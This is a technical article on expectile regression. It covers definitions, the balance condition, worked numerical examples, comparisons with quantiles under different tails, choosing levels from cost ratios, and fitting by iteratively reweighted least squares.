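# Expectile regression for forecasting a whole distribution

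## What an expectile is and why a set of them describes a distribution

Expectile regression estimates how the distribution of a quantity, not only its mean, depends on other quantities. Ordinary least-squares regression fits one curve, which estimates the mean of a target given its predictors. Expectile regression fits several curves to the same data. For each curve, the forecaster chooses a level between 0 and 1 and minimises a weighted sum of squared errors, with one weight for points above the curve and another for points below it. At level 0.5 the weights are equal and the result is ordinary regression. At higher levels the curve lies above the mean, and at lower levels it lies below. The name comes from Newey and Powell's *Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation and Testing* (1987), and people now use the method in finance, insurance and environmental statistics.

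### Why forecast a distribution without assuming its shape

Few decisions need only a forecast of the mean. A hospital manager who expects 40 admissions tomorrow still does not know how many beds to staff, because that depends on how often admissions reach 55 or 60. The manager needs the conditional distribution, which gives the probabilities of all possible values of the target, given the values of the predictors. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, describe a broad consensus across disciplines that forecasts should take this form. Modelling only the mean can also hide the effect of a predictor. A predictor may widen the spread without changing the mean, a pattern called heteroscedasticity, and a regression for the mean will then show no effect. Kneib (2013) warns that this can lead to false conclusions about which predictors matter.

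A simple way to forecast a distribution is to assume that it is normal and estimate its mean and standard deviation. This can give very inaccurate probabilities. Suppose a delay actually follows an exponential distribution with a mean, and therefore a standard deviation, of ten minutes. The chance of a delay above 40 minutes is 1.8%. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation gives 0.13%, about fourteen times too low, and a 16% chance of a delay below zero. More data would make the two estimates more precise but would not correct the tail probability. *Rage Against the Mean* (Kneib, Silbersdorff and Säfken, 2023) reviews four main classes of method, one of which lets several parameters of a chosen family vary with the predictors. That family can be richer than the normal, but someone still has to choose it.

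Quantiles describe a distribution without assuming its shape. The quantile q_α is the value below which the target falls with probability α, so a list of quantiles at, say, 0.05, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.95 sketches the distribution. Bassett and Koenker (1978), in *Regression Quantiles*, showed how to estimate each quantile as a function of predictors by minimising a simple loss. This loss, now often called the pinball loss, is the absolute error weighted by α when the outcome lies above the forecast and by 1−α when it lies below. The forecaster must still choose how each quantile may depend on the predictors, for instance as a straight line.

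It is easy to see why the pinball loss leads to a quantile. Raise the forecast q by a tiny amount. Every outcome above q now costs α less per unit of movement, and every outcome below costs 1−α more. At the best forecast the savings and the costs cancel:

α P(Y > q) = (1−α) P(Y < q)

For a continuous distribution this gives P(Y < q) = α, the definition of the quantile. The condition depends on whether an outcome falls above or below q, but not on how far from q it is.

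### Squared errors with unequal weights

An expectile is what one gets by replacing the absolute error with the squared error and leaving the rest alone. The asymmetric squared loss for a forecast e and an outcome y is

- τ(y−e)² if y is at or above e,
- (1−τ)(y−e)² if y is below e,

and the expectile e_τ is the value of e that minimises its expectation. (Many authors use one letter for both kinds of level; here τ always marks an expectile and α a quantile.) With τ = 0.5 both weights are one half, the loss is half the ordinary squared error, and the minimiser is the mean.

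Now repeat the small upward move. For an outcome at distance d above the forecast, the squared error falls at the rate 2d, so a far outcome yields a larger saving than a near one. The expected loss therefore has the derivative

−2τ E(Y−e)₊ + 2(1−τ) E(e−Y)₊

where (x)₊ means x when x is positive and zero otherwise. The change of weight at y = e adds nothing, since the loss there is zero. Setting the derivative to zero gives the balance condition:

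τ E(Y−e)₊ = (1−τ) E(e−Y)₊

The τ-expectile e_τ is the point at which the average shortfall below it, times 1−τ, equals the average excess above it, times τ. It balances probabilities multiplied by distances, whereas a quantile balances probabilities alone. *An Efficient Hybrid Approach of Quantile and Expectile Regression* (Atanane, Mkhadri and Oualkacha, 2025) gives the same condition as a share, in which outcomes below e_τ account for a fraction τ of the total distance from all outcomes to e_τ. For the 0.8-expectile, 80% of the total distance comes from outcomes below it, but these need not be 80% of the outcomes.

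An expectile can also be interpreted as a price. Let Y be the uncertain payoff of an asset and e its price. Then E(Y−e)₊ is the buyer's expected gain, E(e−Y)₊ is the expected loss, and the balance condition sets the ratio of gain to loss at (1−τ)/τ. An investor who requires an expected gain at least four times the expected loss should therefore pay no more than the 0.2-expectile.

### Five numbers

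Take the sample {1, 2, 3, 4, 10}, with each number equally likely. Its mean is 4, and this is the 0.5-expectile. For the 0.8-expectile, guess that it lies between 4 and 10. Four observations then have weight 0.2 and one has weight 0.8, and the balance condition makes e a weighted average:

(0.2 × (1+2+3+4) + 0.8 × 10) / (4 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 10 / 1.6 = 6.25

The answer lies between 4 and 10, as guessed. The distances from 6.25 down to the four lower numbers add up to 15, and the distance up to 10 is 3.75, so the lower distances make up 15 / 18.75 = 0.8 of the total, which matches τ. The same procedure at τ = 0.2 gives weight 0.8 to the observations 1 and 2 and weight 0.2 to the others, so the expectile is 5.8 / 2.2, or about 2.64.

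*Interpreting Expectiles* (Philipps, 2022) describes an upper expectile as the value that would be the mean if outcomes above it were more likely than they are. At τ = 0.8, an outcome above the expectile counts four times as much as one below. The 0.8 expectile of {1, 2, 3, 4, 10} is therefore 6.25, the plain mean of {1, 2, 3, 4, 10, 10, 10, 10}.

Now change the 10 to 20 and leave the other four numbers alone.

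| | {1, 2, 3, 4, 10} | {1, 2, 3, 4, 20} |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2-expectile | 2.64 | 3.43 |
| 0.5-expectile (mean) | 4 | 6 |
| 0.8-expectile | 6.25 | 11.25 |
| Median | 3 | 3 |

The median stays at 3, and every other quantile at a level below 0.8 is also unchanged, because the largest number is still the largest. All three expectiles move, even the lower one, which is far from the number that changed. This is because each expectile is a weighted average of all the observations, and the weights, τ and 1−τ, are never zero.

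Expectiles are appealing for forecasting because they differ between the two samples at every level, and the difference between the samples matters to anyone who pays for each unit of excess. The fit also uses the size of each observation, not just its rank, which tends to make estimates more precise when the data are close to normal.

The drawback of expectiles is that they are sensitive to bad data. If someone mistypes the 10 as 100, the 0.8-expectile jumps to 51.25, and the 0.2-expectile, which is meant to be a low value, rises to 8.24, above four of the five observations. Abdous and Remillard (1995), in *Relating Quantiles and Expectiles Under Weighted-Symmetry*, state the contrast with quantiles formally. The gross-error sensitivity of an expectile, the largest influence that a small contamination anywhere on the line can have, is infinite, while that of a quantile is bounded. They also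 point out that the comparison reverses for small disturbances such as rounding. If the 3 in the original sample becomes 3.4, the median moves by 0.4, whereas none of the three expectiles moves by more than 0.08. The choice therefore depends on which fault the data are more likely to have. In most forecasting data, wild values are probably the greater worry.

Heavy tails cause a similar problem even when every observation is correct. Holzmann and Klar (2015), in *Expectile Asymptotics*, show that if the variance is infinite but the mean is finite, sample expectiles still converge to the true ones, but more slowly than usual. When the probability of exceeding y falls off like y to the power −1.5, halving the typical error takes about eight times as much data instead of the usual four. A sample quantile still converges at the usual rate under such tails if the density at the quantile is positive.

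### Basic properties

An expectile exists if and only if the distribution has a finite mean, as Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve state in *An expectile computation cookbook*. Quantiles do not need this condition. The Cauchy distribution, for example, has quantiles at every level but no expectiles, because its tails are so heavy that it has no mean. Atanane and colleagues name high-frequency trading data and market crashes as cases where a finite mean may be too strong an assumption.

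Expectiles don't require a finite variance, although the definition seems to call for one. If the variance is infinite, the expected squared loss is infinite for every forecast, so it can't be used to choose between them. Klar (2026), in *Circular Expectiles*, gives the standard fix, which is to subtract the loss at zero from the loss at e and minimise the expected difference. This gives the same balance condition, which involves only distances, not their squares.

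Each level has exactly one expectile. As e rises, the excess E(Y−e)₊ never increases and the shortfall E(e−Y)₊ never decreases, and at least one of them is always changing, so the two sides of the balance condition are equal at a single value of e. By contrast, a level can have more than one quantile. For example, any number from 4 to 10 is a 0.8-quantile of {1, 2, 3, 4, 10}.

Expectiles increase strictly with τ, because raising τ with e fixed makes the excess side of the balance outweigh the shortfall side until e moves up. True expectile curves for different levels therefore never cross, though fitted ones can. As τ goes from 0 to 1, e_τ moves continuously through every value strictly between the smallest and largest possible outcomes (which may be infinite), even when the outcome takes only a few values. For a fair coin scored 0 or 1, the τ-expectile is τ, while the quantile jumps from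 0 to 1 at level one half.

If a and b are constants and b is positive, the τ-expectile of a + bY is a + b e_τ, so expectiles in degrees Celsius convert to Fahrenheit with the usual formula. If b is negative, the τ-expectile is a + b e_{1−τ}. For example, the 0.9-expectile of a loss is minus the 0.1-expectile of the corresponding profit. The expectiles of a symmetric distribution at τ and 1−τ are therefore equally far from the mean, on opposite sides.

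Expectiles do not carry over under other transformations, which matters to forecasters who model the logarithm of sales or prices. The mean of {1, 2, 3, 4, 10} is 4, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 2.99. The median is 3 either way, because an increasing transformation preserves ranks.

### Why the full set of expectiles determines the distribution

Schulze Waltrup, Sobotka and colleagues (2015) note in *Expectile and quantile regression* that quantiles are the inverse of the distribution function F(t), the probability that Y is at most t, while expectiles have no such direct interpretation. It is therefore less obvious that expectiles contain all the information in F, but a short proof shows that they do.

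Write μ for the mean and define the mean exceedance π(t) = E(Y−t)₊, the expected amount by which Y exceeds t, counted as zero when it does not. Any number is its positive part minus its negative part, so E(Y−t)₊ − E(t−Y)₊ = μ − t. The expected shortfall below t is therefore π(t) + t − μ. Put this into the balance condition at t = e_τ:

τ π(e_τ) = (1−τ)(π(e_τ) + e_τ − μ)

Collecting the terms in π gives, for every τ other than one half,

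π(e_τ) = (1−τ)(e_τ − μ) / (2τ−1)

The right side contains only expectiles and their levels, since μ is the 0.5-expectile. Each expectile therefore gives the value of π at one point. Because e_τ takes every value between the smallest and largest possible outcomes, the full set determines π everywhere in that range except at μ, where the formula gives 0/0. Since π is continuous, its value at μ is the limit of its values at nearby points.

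The last step goes from π to F. Raise t by a tiny amount δ. Every outcome above t now exceeds it by δ less, so π falls by δ times P(Y > t). In other words, π′(t) = −(1 − F(t)), or

F(t) = 1 + π′(t)

Where a single value has positive probability, π has a kink, and the formula holds with the slope to the right of the kink. F is 0 below the range of possible outcomes and 1 above it. Two distributions with the same expectiles therefore have the same π and the same F. Newey and Powell noted this result for sufficiently regular distributions, and Daouia and colleagues state it for all distributions with a finite mean. In regression, the same argument applies at each setting of the predictors, so the full set of expectile curves determines the whole conditional distribution.

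For the five numbers, the 0.8-expectile is 6.25, so the formula gives π(6.25) = 0.2 × 2.25 / 0.6 = 0.75. A direct calculation gives the same value, because only the 10 exceeds 6.25, by 3.75, and one fifth of that is 0.75. The 0.9-expectile is 7.69, which gives π(7.69) = 0.46. Between the two points π falls by 0.29 over a distance of 1.44, a slope of −0.2. The slope equals F − 1, so F = 0.8 there, and four of the five numbers do lie below.

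Eberl and Klar (2021), in *Stochastic orders and measures of skewness and dispersion based on expectiles*, write the identity the other way round, with the level as a function of the value:

τ = (π(t) − μ + t) / (2π(t) − μ + t)

As t increases, the right-hand side rises from 0 to 1, so it is a distribution function. M. C. Jones is credited with noticing in 1994 that the expectiles of Y are therefore the ordinary quantiles of a second distribution, built from that of Y. Which expectile of Y equals which quantile of Y itself depends on the distribution of Y.

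The theorem requires expectiles at every level, but a forecaster fits only some, and these do not fully determine the distribution. The mean and one expectile on each side of it give π at two points, and therefore the average of F between those points, but not how F varies between them. For the five numbers, the expectiles at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 imply that F averages 0.70 between 2.64 and 6.25. F rises there in steps, from 0.4 through 0.6 to 0.8. Replacing the steps with a smooth curve that has the same average would leave all three expectiles unchanged. More closely spaced levels leave less room for such differences.

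### Origins

The idea of weighting squared errors unequally is older than the word expectile. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues trace it to *On the Estimation of Production Frontiers* (Aigner, Amemiya and Poirier, 1976). A production frontier is the most output that firms can obtain from given inputs. Most firms should fall below it, so a curve fitted through the middle of the data would be too low. Aigner and his coauthors also argued more generally that errors in opposite directions can have unequal consequences.

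Newey and Powell instead used expectiles in 1987 to test the assumptions behind linear regression. If the errors have the same distribution whatever the predictors, the shifting property makes the expectile lines at different levels parallel, so a difference in slope is evidence of heteroscedasticity. If the errors are symmetric, the lines at τ and 1−τ lie equally far from the line for the mean. Newey and Powell's tests compared well in efficiency with the alternatives of the time. They also presented the estimators as a convenient way to describe the conditional distribution that was easier to calculate than regression quantiles and had similar properties.

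In *Regression Percentiles Using Asymmetric Squared Error Loss*, Efron (1991) used asymmetric least squares to estimate percentiles of a response given many predictors. He found the method easy to compute and reasonably efficient under normality, but he also saw the robustness problem. Atanane and colleagues credit him with proposing an exponent of 1.5 on the error as a compromise between the absolute error of quantile regression and the squared error of expectile regression. Their own hybrid takes a weighted average of the two losses.

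Quantile regression was nonetheless far more popular. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues counted about 1,850 citations of Koenker and Bassett's paper by November 2013, against about 100 of Newey and Powell's, and attributed the gap to expectiles' lack of an intuitive interpretation. Much of the later interest in expectiles came from finance. Daouia and colleagues explain that expectiles are the only risk measures that depend on the distribution alone, satisfy the axioms of coherence, and allow forecasts to be checked directly against outcomes with a suitable score. One of those axioms is that merging two portfolios must not increase the total measured risk.

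## Choosing the levels to forecast

The level of a quantile is the probability of an outcome below it, while the level of an expectile is the share of the total distance between outcomes and the expectile that comes from outcomes below it. Quantiles and expectiles at the same level therefore usually differ. *Financial applications of expectiles* (Bellini, 2019) gives −1.645 as the 0.05-quantile of the standard normal distribution and −1.140 as its 0.05-expectile. An outcome from this distribution falls below −1.140 about 12.7% of the time, so the interval between the 0.05- and 0.95-expectiles contains about 75% of outcomes, not the 90% that a forecaster might expect.

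### Matching an expectile to a quantile

The level correspondence h(α) is the expectile level whose expectile equals the α-quantile. To calculate it, place the forecast at q_α and work out what share of the total distance comes from outcomes below. Write G(q) for the part of the mean that comes from outcomes at or below q, that is, the expected value of Y with all higher outcomes counted as zero. The average shortfall below q_α is then α q_α − G(q_α), the average excess above it is μ − G(q_α) − (1−α) q_α, and the share is

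h(α) = (α q_α − G(q_α)) / (μ − 2G(q_α) − (1−2α) q_α)

Yao and Tong published this formula in 1996. *Expectiles and M-quantiles are quantiles* (Jones, 1994) gives the same thing in a form that is easier to picture, through the second distribution whose ordinary quantiles are the expectiles of Y. Call its distribution function J:

J(t) = 1 − π(t) / (2π(t) + t − μ)

For any value t, F(t) is its quantile level and J(t) is its expectile level. So h(α) = J(q_α), and a plot of F and J on the same axes shows both levels for every value.

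The uniform distribution between 0 and 1 makes a good first case. The average shortfall below t is t²/2 and the average excess is (1−t)²/2, so J(t) = t²/(t² + (1−t)²). Solving J(t) = τ for t gives

e_τ = √τ / (√τ + √(1−τ))

At τ = 0.9 the ratio of the two square roots is 3, so the 0.9-expectile is 3/4 = 0.75, much closer to the centre than the 0.9-quantile, which is 0.9. J rises twice as fast as F at the centre and is flat at both ends. Most expectile levels therefore give values near the middle of the distribution, and only very extreme levels give values near the edges.

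Other distributions have the same pattern to a different degree, and the table gives h(α) for three of them. The normal column comes from Taylor (2021), *Evaluating Quantile-Bounded and Expectile-Bounded Interval Forecasts*, and the other two follow from the formula.

| Quantile level α | Uniform | Normal | Student t, 3 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00145 | 0.0054 |
| 0.025 | 0.0007 | 0.00477 | 0.0142 |
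| 0.10 | 0.0122 | 0.03438 | 0.067 |

The 1% quantile can thus be the expectile at level 0.0001 or at level 0.005, depending on the distribution. In *Assessing Value at Risk with CARE, the Conditional AutoRegressive Expectile Models*, Kuan, Yeh and Hsu found the same ordering in their simulations, where thicker tails gave a higher h(α) for α below one half.

The correspondence can also change with the values of the predictors. If the predictors only shift and stretch the conditional distribution, quantiles and expectiles shift and stretch together and h stays the same. If the predictors change its shape, a single expectile curve follows different quantile levels at different predictor values. Kuan and colleagues count this as an advantage for measuring risk, since the tail probability then adapts to the data, but it is a drawback for forecasters who need intervals with fixed coverage, such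 as 95%.

### When expectiles lie outside the quantiles

For the uniform and normal distributions, every expectile lies nearer the centre than the quantile of the same level. Bellini notes that this holds for the most common distributions, with the expectile and quantile curves meeting at a single level. That level is one half in a symmetric distribution, and skewness moves it.

Take again the exponential delay with a mean of ten minutes:

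| Level | Quantile (minutes) | Expectile (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 2.9 |
| 0.50 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.95 | 30.0 | 24.9 |

The curves meet at a level of about 0.80, where both are 15.9 minutes. Between 0.5 and 0.8 the expectile is above the quantile, because the long right tail pulls it up. In Taylor's plot of h(α) for a right-skewed distribution, the curve is likewise below the line of equal levels over most of its range.

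Very heavy tails have a similar effect at extreme levels, and a simple approximation is available. Suppose that P(Y > t) falls off like t to the power −β for large t, as in the Pareto distribution, where β is the tail index. A smaller β means a heavier tail. The mean is finite if β is above 1, and the variance if β is above 2.

The mean exceedance π(t) is the area under the curve of P(Y > y) from t upwards, since its slope is −P(Y > t). For a pure power law, that area is

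π(t) = t P(Y > t) / (β−1)

For tails that only approach a power law, *Asymptotic multivariate expectiles* (2017) takes the same relation as a limit from a theorem of Karamata. Now put t = e_τ into Jones's formula, which gives 1−τ = π(e_τ) / (2π(e_τ) + e_τ − μ). Far out in the tail, π(e_τ) and μ are both small beside e_τ, so 1−τ is close to π(e_τ)/e_τ. Substituting for π gives

P(Y > e_τ) ≈ (β−1)(1−τ)

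The outcome exceeds the τ-quantile with probability 1−τ. So if β is above 2, the outcome exceeds the expectile more often than the quantile, and the expectile lies closer to the center. If β is between 1 and 2, the variance is infinite and the expectile lies farther out than the quantile. The ratio e_τ/q_τ tends to (β−1)^(−1/β) as τ approaches 1, which is 0.79 for β = 3 and 1.59 for β = 1.5. Bellini and Di Bernardino (2017) also study this limit in *Risk management with expectiles*. According to *Relative Bound and Asymptotic Comparison of Expectile with Respect to Expected Shortfall* (2019), they relate extreme expectiles to quantiles for tails of this type, and comparing the two gives an estimate of the tail index.

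Under the approximation, expectiles and quantiles of the same level agree when β = 2. In 1992 Koenker found a distribution for which they agree exactly at every level. It is a rescaled Student t with 2 degrees of freedom, so its tail index is 2, and its distribution function is F(y) = ½(1 + y/√(4+y²)).

*Tail risk inference via expectiles in heavy-tailed time series* (2020) uses the relation in reverse to estimate the tail index from the share of observations above a high expectile. If 2% of observations lie above the fitted 0.99-expectile, then β − 1 is about 2 and β is about 3.

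The approximation can be rough at the levels most forecasters use. For a Student t with 3 degrees of freedom, the outcome exceeds the 0.99-expectile 1.8% of the time, close to the predicted 2%. For a Pareto distribution that starts at 1 and has the same β, the 0.99-expectile is 4.23 by the exact equation from Daouia and colleagues, and the outcome exceeds it only 1.3% of the time. The mean of this Pareto distribution is 1.5, which is not small compared with 4.23.

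### What happens to an interval when the tails change

Taylor's comparison shows how much the shape of the distribution matters. He scaled three distributions to mean 0 and variance 1: a normal, a Student t with 4 degrees of freedom, and a skewed t with a long right tail. For three quantile intervals, he found the expectile levels that reproduce them exactly under the normal, then applied those levels to the other two distributions.

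| Levels of the bounds | Normal | Student t | Skewed t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantiles 0.01, 0.99 | −2.33, 2.33 | −2.65, 2.65 | −1.99, 3.16 |
| Expectiles 0.00145, 0.99855 | −2.33, 2.33 | −3.48, 3.48 | −2.42, 4.36 |
| Quantiles 0.025, 0.975 | −1.96, 1.96 | −1.96, 1.96 | −1.56, 2.27 |
| Expectiles 0.00477, 0.99523 | −1.96, 1.96 | −2.50, 2.50 | −1.81, 3.07 |
| Quantiles 0.10, 0.90 | −1.28, 1.28 | −1.08, 1.08 | −0.99, 1.14 |
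| Expectiles 0.03438, 0.96562 | −1.28, 1.28 | −1.32, 1.32 | −1.05, 1.54 |

Going from the normal to the Student t widens the outermost quantile interval by 14% and the matching expectile interval by 49%. The middle quantile interval does not change to two decimals, although the tails beyond it are much fatter. The matching expectile interval widens by 28%. Taylor concludes that a forecaster watching for changes in skewness or tail weight is more likely to notice them in an expectile interval.

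Under the Student t, the three expectile intervals contain 99.2%, 97.6% and 86.5% of outcomes, compared with 98%, 95% and 80% under the normal distribution. Expectile levels matched under a normal distribution are therefore a poor way to get a stated coverage from fat-tailed data.

To forecast day-ahead electricity prices on the Nordic exchange Nord Pool, a series with frequent spikes, Taylor tried different levels until the intervals contained roughly 95% and 80% of the observations. He settled on 0.01 with 0.99 and 0.05 with 0.95. On normal data, those pairs would contain only about 91% and 75%.

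### Taking a single level from costs

Some forecasters need one number, not a distribution, and then the costs of error can set the level. Suppose that the cost of an error grows with its square, and that forecasting too low costs k times as much as forecasting too high by the same amount. The expected cost is then the asymmetric squared loss with τ/(1−τ) = k, so

τ = k / (1+k)

Equal costs give 0.5, and a fourfold cost of forecasting too low gives 0.8.

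The assumption that costs grow with the square of the error affects the best order. If a shop instead loses $4 on each missed sale and $1 on each unsold item, its costs grow in proportion to the error, and its best order is the 0.8-quantile of demand. If demand is normal with a standard deviation of 100 units, the 0.8-quantile is 84 units above the mean, while the 0.8-expectile is only 55 units above it. Squared loss is better where large errors do disproportionate damage, for instance where a small shortage delays an order and a large one loses the customer.

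Few organisations write down their cost ratio. Guler, Ng and Xiao (2017), in *Mincer–Zarnowitz quantile and expectile regressions for forecast evaluations under aysmmetric loss functions*, infer it from past forecasts. They fit expectile regressions of the outcomes on the forecasts at a range of levels. If the forecaster was minimising asymmetric squared loss at level τ, the fitted line at that level should have intercept 0 and slope 1, so they keep the levels at which a test does not reject those values.

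For the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts of US economic growth from 1969 to 2000, the surviving levels were 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. At these levels, forecasting growth too high counts between 1.22 and 1.86 times as much as forecasting it too low by the same amount. Guler and colleagues analysed 90 series of shipments by a manufacturer of electronic components, with forecasts one to twelve months ahead. The levels clustered around 0.8, where forecasting too low counts about four times as much as forecasting too high by the same amount.

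These ratios assume that the forecasters chose well and that the analysis uses the right type of loss. A forecaster who is too optimistic about sales will forecast too high, just like one who fears running out of stock. Guler and colleagues also ran the analysis with the pinball loss and again got about 0.8 for the manufacturer. With normal errors the two results would conflict, because the 0.8-quantile of a normal distribution is its 0.895-expectile, which implies a cost ratio of 8.5, not 4. With right-skewed errors they can both be right, as in the delay example, where the two curves meet near 0.8. I would trust the direction of the manufacturer's preference more than the ratio of 4.

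A level can also represent the trade-off in a decision. Kuan and colleagues consider a clearing house that sets a margin, the deposit a trader must hold against losses. The house bears a shortfall if the loss exceeds the margin, and otherwise some of the capital sits idle. When the margin is minus the τ-expectile of the return, τ is the expected cost of the shortfall divided by the total expected cost of the shortfall and idle capital, so a more prudent house picks a smaller τ.

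Ehm and colleagues give a reading in terms of tax. An investor can pay a fixed amount θ for an uncertain future revenue Y. The state taxes profits at rate κ_G and lets the investor deduct losses at rate κ_L. The expected payoff after tax is

(1−κ_G) E(Y−θ)₊ − (1−κ_L) E(θ−Y)₊

This is positive exactly when θ is below the expectile at level

τ = (1−κ_G) / (2 − κ_G − κ_L)

If profits are taxed and losses deducted at the same rate, the level is one half, and the investor compares the price with the mean. If the state taxes profits at 50% and allows no deduction for losses, the level is 1/3, so the investor should demand a lower price. As with the shop, the gain or loss is proportional to the error, but the answer is an expectile rather than a quantile because the investor decides whether to buy at a given price, not how much to order. If the possible gain and loss are fixed amounts, the answer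 is again a quantile. A bettor who gains 3 when the outcome exceeds a threshold and loses 1 otherwise should bet when the 0.75-quantile is above the threshold.

### A grid for the whole distribution

Forecasting the whole conditional distribution requires many expectile levels, with extra ones near 0 and 1, because evenly spaced levels leave wide gaps in the tails. Under a normal distribution, 0.6% of the probability lies between the 0.50- and 0.51-expectiles, but 2.7% lies between the 0.01- and 0.02-expectiles. Another 4.3% lies below the 0.01-expectile, where a grid that starts at 0.01 has no levels.

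Schulze Waltrup and colleagues used two such grids. Both contain every hundredth from 0.01 to 0.99.

- The first adds 0.0001, 0.001, 0.999 and 0.9999, which makes 103 levels. In their experience this is usually enough for quantiles between 1% and 99%.
- The second, which they used to estimate expected shortfall for a French stock index, adds 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005, 0.995, 0.999 and 0.9995, which makes 105.

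The values of h(α) explain the outermost levels. The 0.001-expectile lies at the 0.7% quantile for a normal target but at the 3.1% quantile for a uniform one, for which the 0.0001-expectile lies just below the 1% quantile. Targets with short tails therefore need more extreme expectile levels than targets with long tails to reach the same quantile.

For large samples, Schulze Waltrup and colleagues suggest making the number of levels proportional to the sample size. In their simulations, they fitted 159 levels to 199 observations and 459 levels to 499. Converting the larger set into a distribution function took about seven seconds.

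When a grid stops too early, the clearest sign is that the fitted distribution ends too soon. To convert expectiles into a distribution, Schulze Waltrup and colleagues place an artificial endpoint beyond the last expectile, at a distance equal to the gap between the last two. For the exponential delays, the 0.98- and 0.99-expectiles are 31.2 and 36.2 minutes, so with a grid that stops at 0.99 the fitted distribution ends at 41.2 minutes and gives no probability to the 1.6% of delays that are longer. Adding the levels 0.999 and 0.9999, whose expectiles are 54.2 and 73.6 minutes, moves the endpoint to 93 minutes.

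Gaps inside the grid are harder to see. Interpolating the distribution function linearly between neighbouring expectiles makes the fitted density piecewise constant, so a sparse grid gives it only a few wide steps. To check the grid, the forecaster can refit with twice as many levels and compare the quantiles and probabilities that the forecast is for. If they change by more than the forecaster can tolerate, the first grid was too coarse.

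Adding more extreme levels stops helping once the expectiles are close to the largest or smallest observation. In a sample of 200 normal observations, the 0.9999-expectile typically lies only about 0.05 standard deviations below the largest observation, so a still higher level would add almost nothing. Schulze Waltrup and colleagues found that small numerical errors at levels near 0 and 1 can make the estimated distribution function decrease, and they prevent this with a constraint and a small penalty on roughness.

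## Fitting a linear expectile regression

A linear expectile regression assumes that the expectile at each chosen level is a linear function of the predictors:

e_τ(Y | x) = x′β(τ)

Here x is the list of predictor values, with a 1 in front for the intercept, and β(τ) is the list of coefficients for level τ. Each level has its own coefficients. To estimate them from n observations, the forecaster minimises the asymmetric squared loss added up over the data:

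Σ wᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β)², with wᵢ = τ if yᵢ is at or above xᵢ′β, and wᵢ = 1−τ if it is below

The weights depend on where the line lies, and the line depends on the weights, so no single formula gives the answer.

### The reweighting algorithm

If the weights were known, the best coefficients would follow from ordinary weighted least squares:

β = (Σ wᵢ xᵢ xᵢ′)⁻¹ Σ wᵢ xᵢ yᵢ

Iteratively reweighted least squares starts from a guess at the weights and corrects it:

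1. Fit an ordinary least-squares regression.
2. Give weight τ to every observation on or above the fitted line, and 1−τ to every observation below it.
3. Refit with these weights, using the formula above.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no observation changes its weight.

For the sample {1, 2, 3, 4, 10} again, with τ = 0.8 and no predictors, the first fit is the mean, 4. The numbers 4 and 10 are at or above it and get weight 0.8, and the others get 0.2, so the second fit is 12.4 / 2.2 = 5.64. The 4 is now below the fit, so its weight drops to 0.2 and the third fit is 10 / 1.6 = 6.25. No number in the sample lies between 5.64 and 6.25, so the weights stay the same and the algorithm stops.

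When the weights stop changing, the fitted line satisfies Σ wᵢ xᵢ (yᵢ − xᵢ′β) = 0, where the weights are computed from that same line. The left side is the gradient of the loss, up to a constant, and because the loss is convex, the line minimizes it. For a single expectile, Patel, Gupte and colleagues (2026) show in *Reinforcement learning with an expectile-based objective* that the expected loss has a curvature of at least 2 min(τ, 1−τ) everywhere, so there is only one minimum. The minimum is also unique in regression as long as no predictor is an exact linear combination of the others. For the intercept, the equation is the balance condition applied to the sample.

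The algorithm usually needs only a few rounds. Lee, Ullah and Wang (2018), in *The Second-order Asymptotic Properties of Asymmetric Least Squares Estimation*, ran it on 10,000 simulated samples per setting and found that it converged quickly from any starting value. A single round can still overshoot. With τ = 0.99 and a start just above 10, all five numbers lie below the start, so the next fit is the mean, where the loss is about fifteen times higher than at the start. Two more rounds reach the answer, 9.71. In general, each round moves in a direction that at first lowers the loss, so a program that halves any step that raises the loss will reach the minimum. The R package expectreg, by Schulze Waltrup and colleagues, fits each level separately by reweighting and can return the covariance matrix of the estimates.

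Quantile regression needs a different method, because the pinball loss has a kink at zero and no curvature elsewhere. The usual approach splits each residual into a part above the line, uᵢ, and a part below it, vᵢ, and solves a linear program:

minimise Σ (α uᵢ + (1−α) vᵢ), subject to yᵢ = xᵢ′β + uᵢ − vᵢ and uᵢ, vᵢ ≥ 0

A standard solver for quantile regression returns a line that passes exactly through at least as many observations as it has coefficients. Another approach is to smooth the kink in the loss. *Quantile regression with generalized multiquadric loss function* (Gao, Zheng and Zhu, 2025) replaces the absolute error |u| with √(c² + u²) for a small c, which lets gradient methods work but introduces a small bias.

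With a few thousand observations and a dozen predictors, expectile and quantile regression both run almost instantly. The difference in computation matters more when predictors outnumber observations. Zhou and Zou (2026) point out in *High-Dimensional Newey–Powell Test via Approximate Message Passing* that expectile regression is then as simple to fit as the lasso (least squares with a penalty on the size of the coefficients), while quantile regression has required special algorithms.

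### What the slopes mean

Suppose that a delivery over x kilometres takes y minutes, where

y = a + bx + (c + dx)ε

The error ε has mean zero and does not depend on x, and c + dx is positive. Shifting and stretching a variable shifts and stretches its expectiles, so the τ-expectile of y is

(a + c e_τ(ε)) + (b + d e_τ(ε)) x

The slope at level τ is therefore b + d e_τ(ε). For a standard normal ε, the 0.9-expectile is about 0.86 and the 0.1-expectile is −0.86. With a = 10, b = 2, c = 1 and d = 0.5, the lines are:

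| Level | Intercept | Slope (minutes per km) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.14 | 1.57 |
| 0.5 | 10.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 10.86 | 2.43 |

With each extra kilometre, the mean delivery time rises by 2 minutes and the 0.9-expectile by 2.43 minutes. These figures describe how the distribution of delivery times differs between distances. They do not imply that a particular slow delivery would take 2.43 minutes longer if the address were a kilometre farther away.

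If d is zero, the lines are parallel. If b is zero and d is not, the effect of distance appears only in the slopes at levels other than 0.5. Quantile regression has the same structure, with the quantile of ε in place of the expectile. Its slope at α = 0.9 would be 2.64.

### Standard errors

In large samples of independent observations, the estimates are approximately normal around the true coefficients, with covariance W⁻¹VW⁻¹/n, where

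W = E(w x x′) and V = E(w² u² x x′)

and u is the distance of the target from the true line. To estimate the covariance, the forecaster puts the final weights wᵢ and the residuals rᵢ into

(Σ wᵢ xᵢ xᵢ′)⁻¹ (Σ wᵢ² rᵢ² xᵢ xᵢ′) (Σ wᵢ xᵢ xᵢ′)⁻¹

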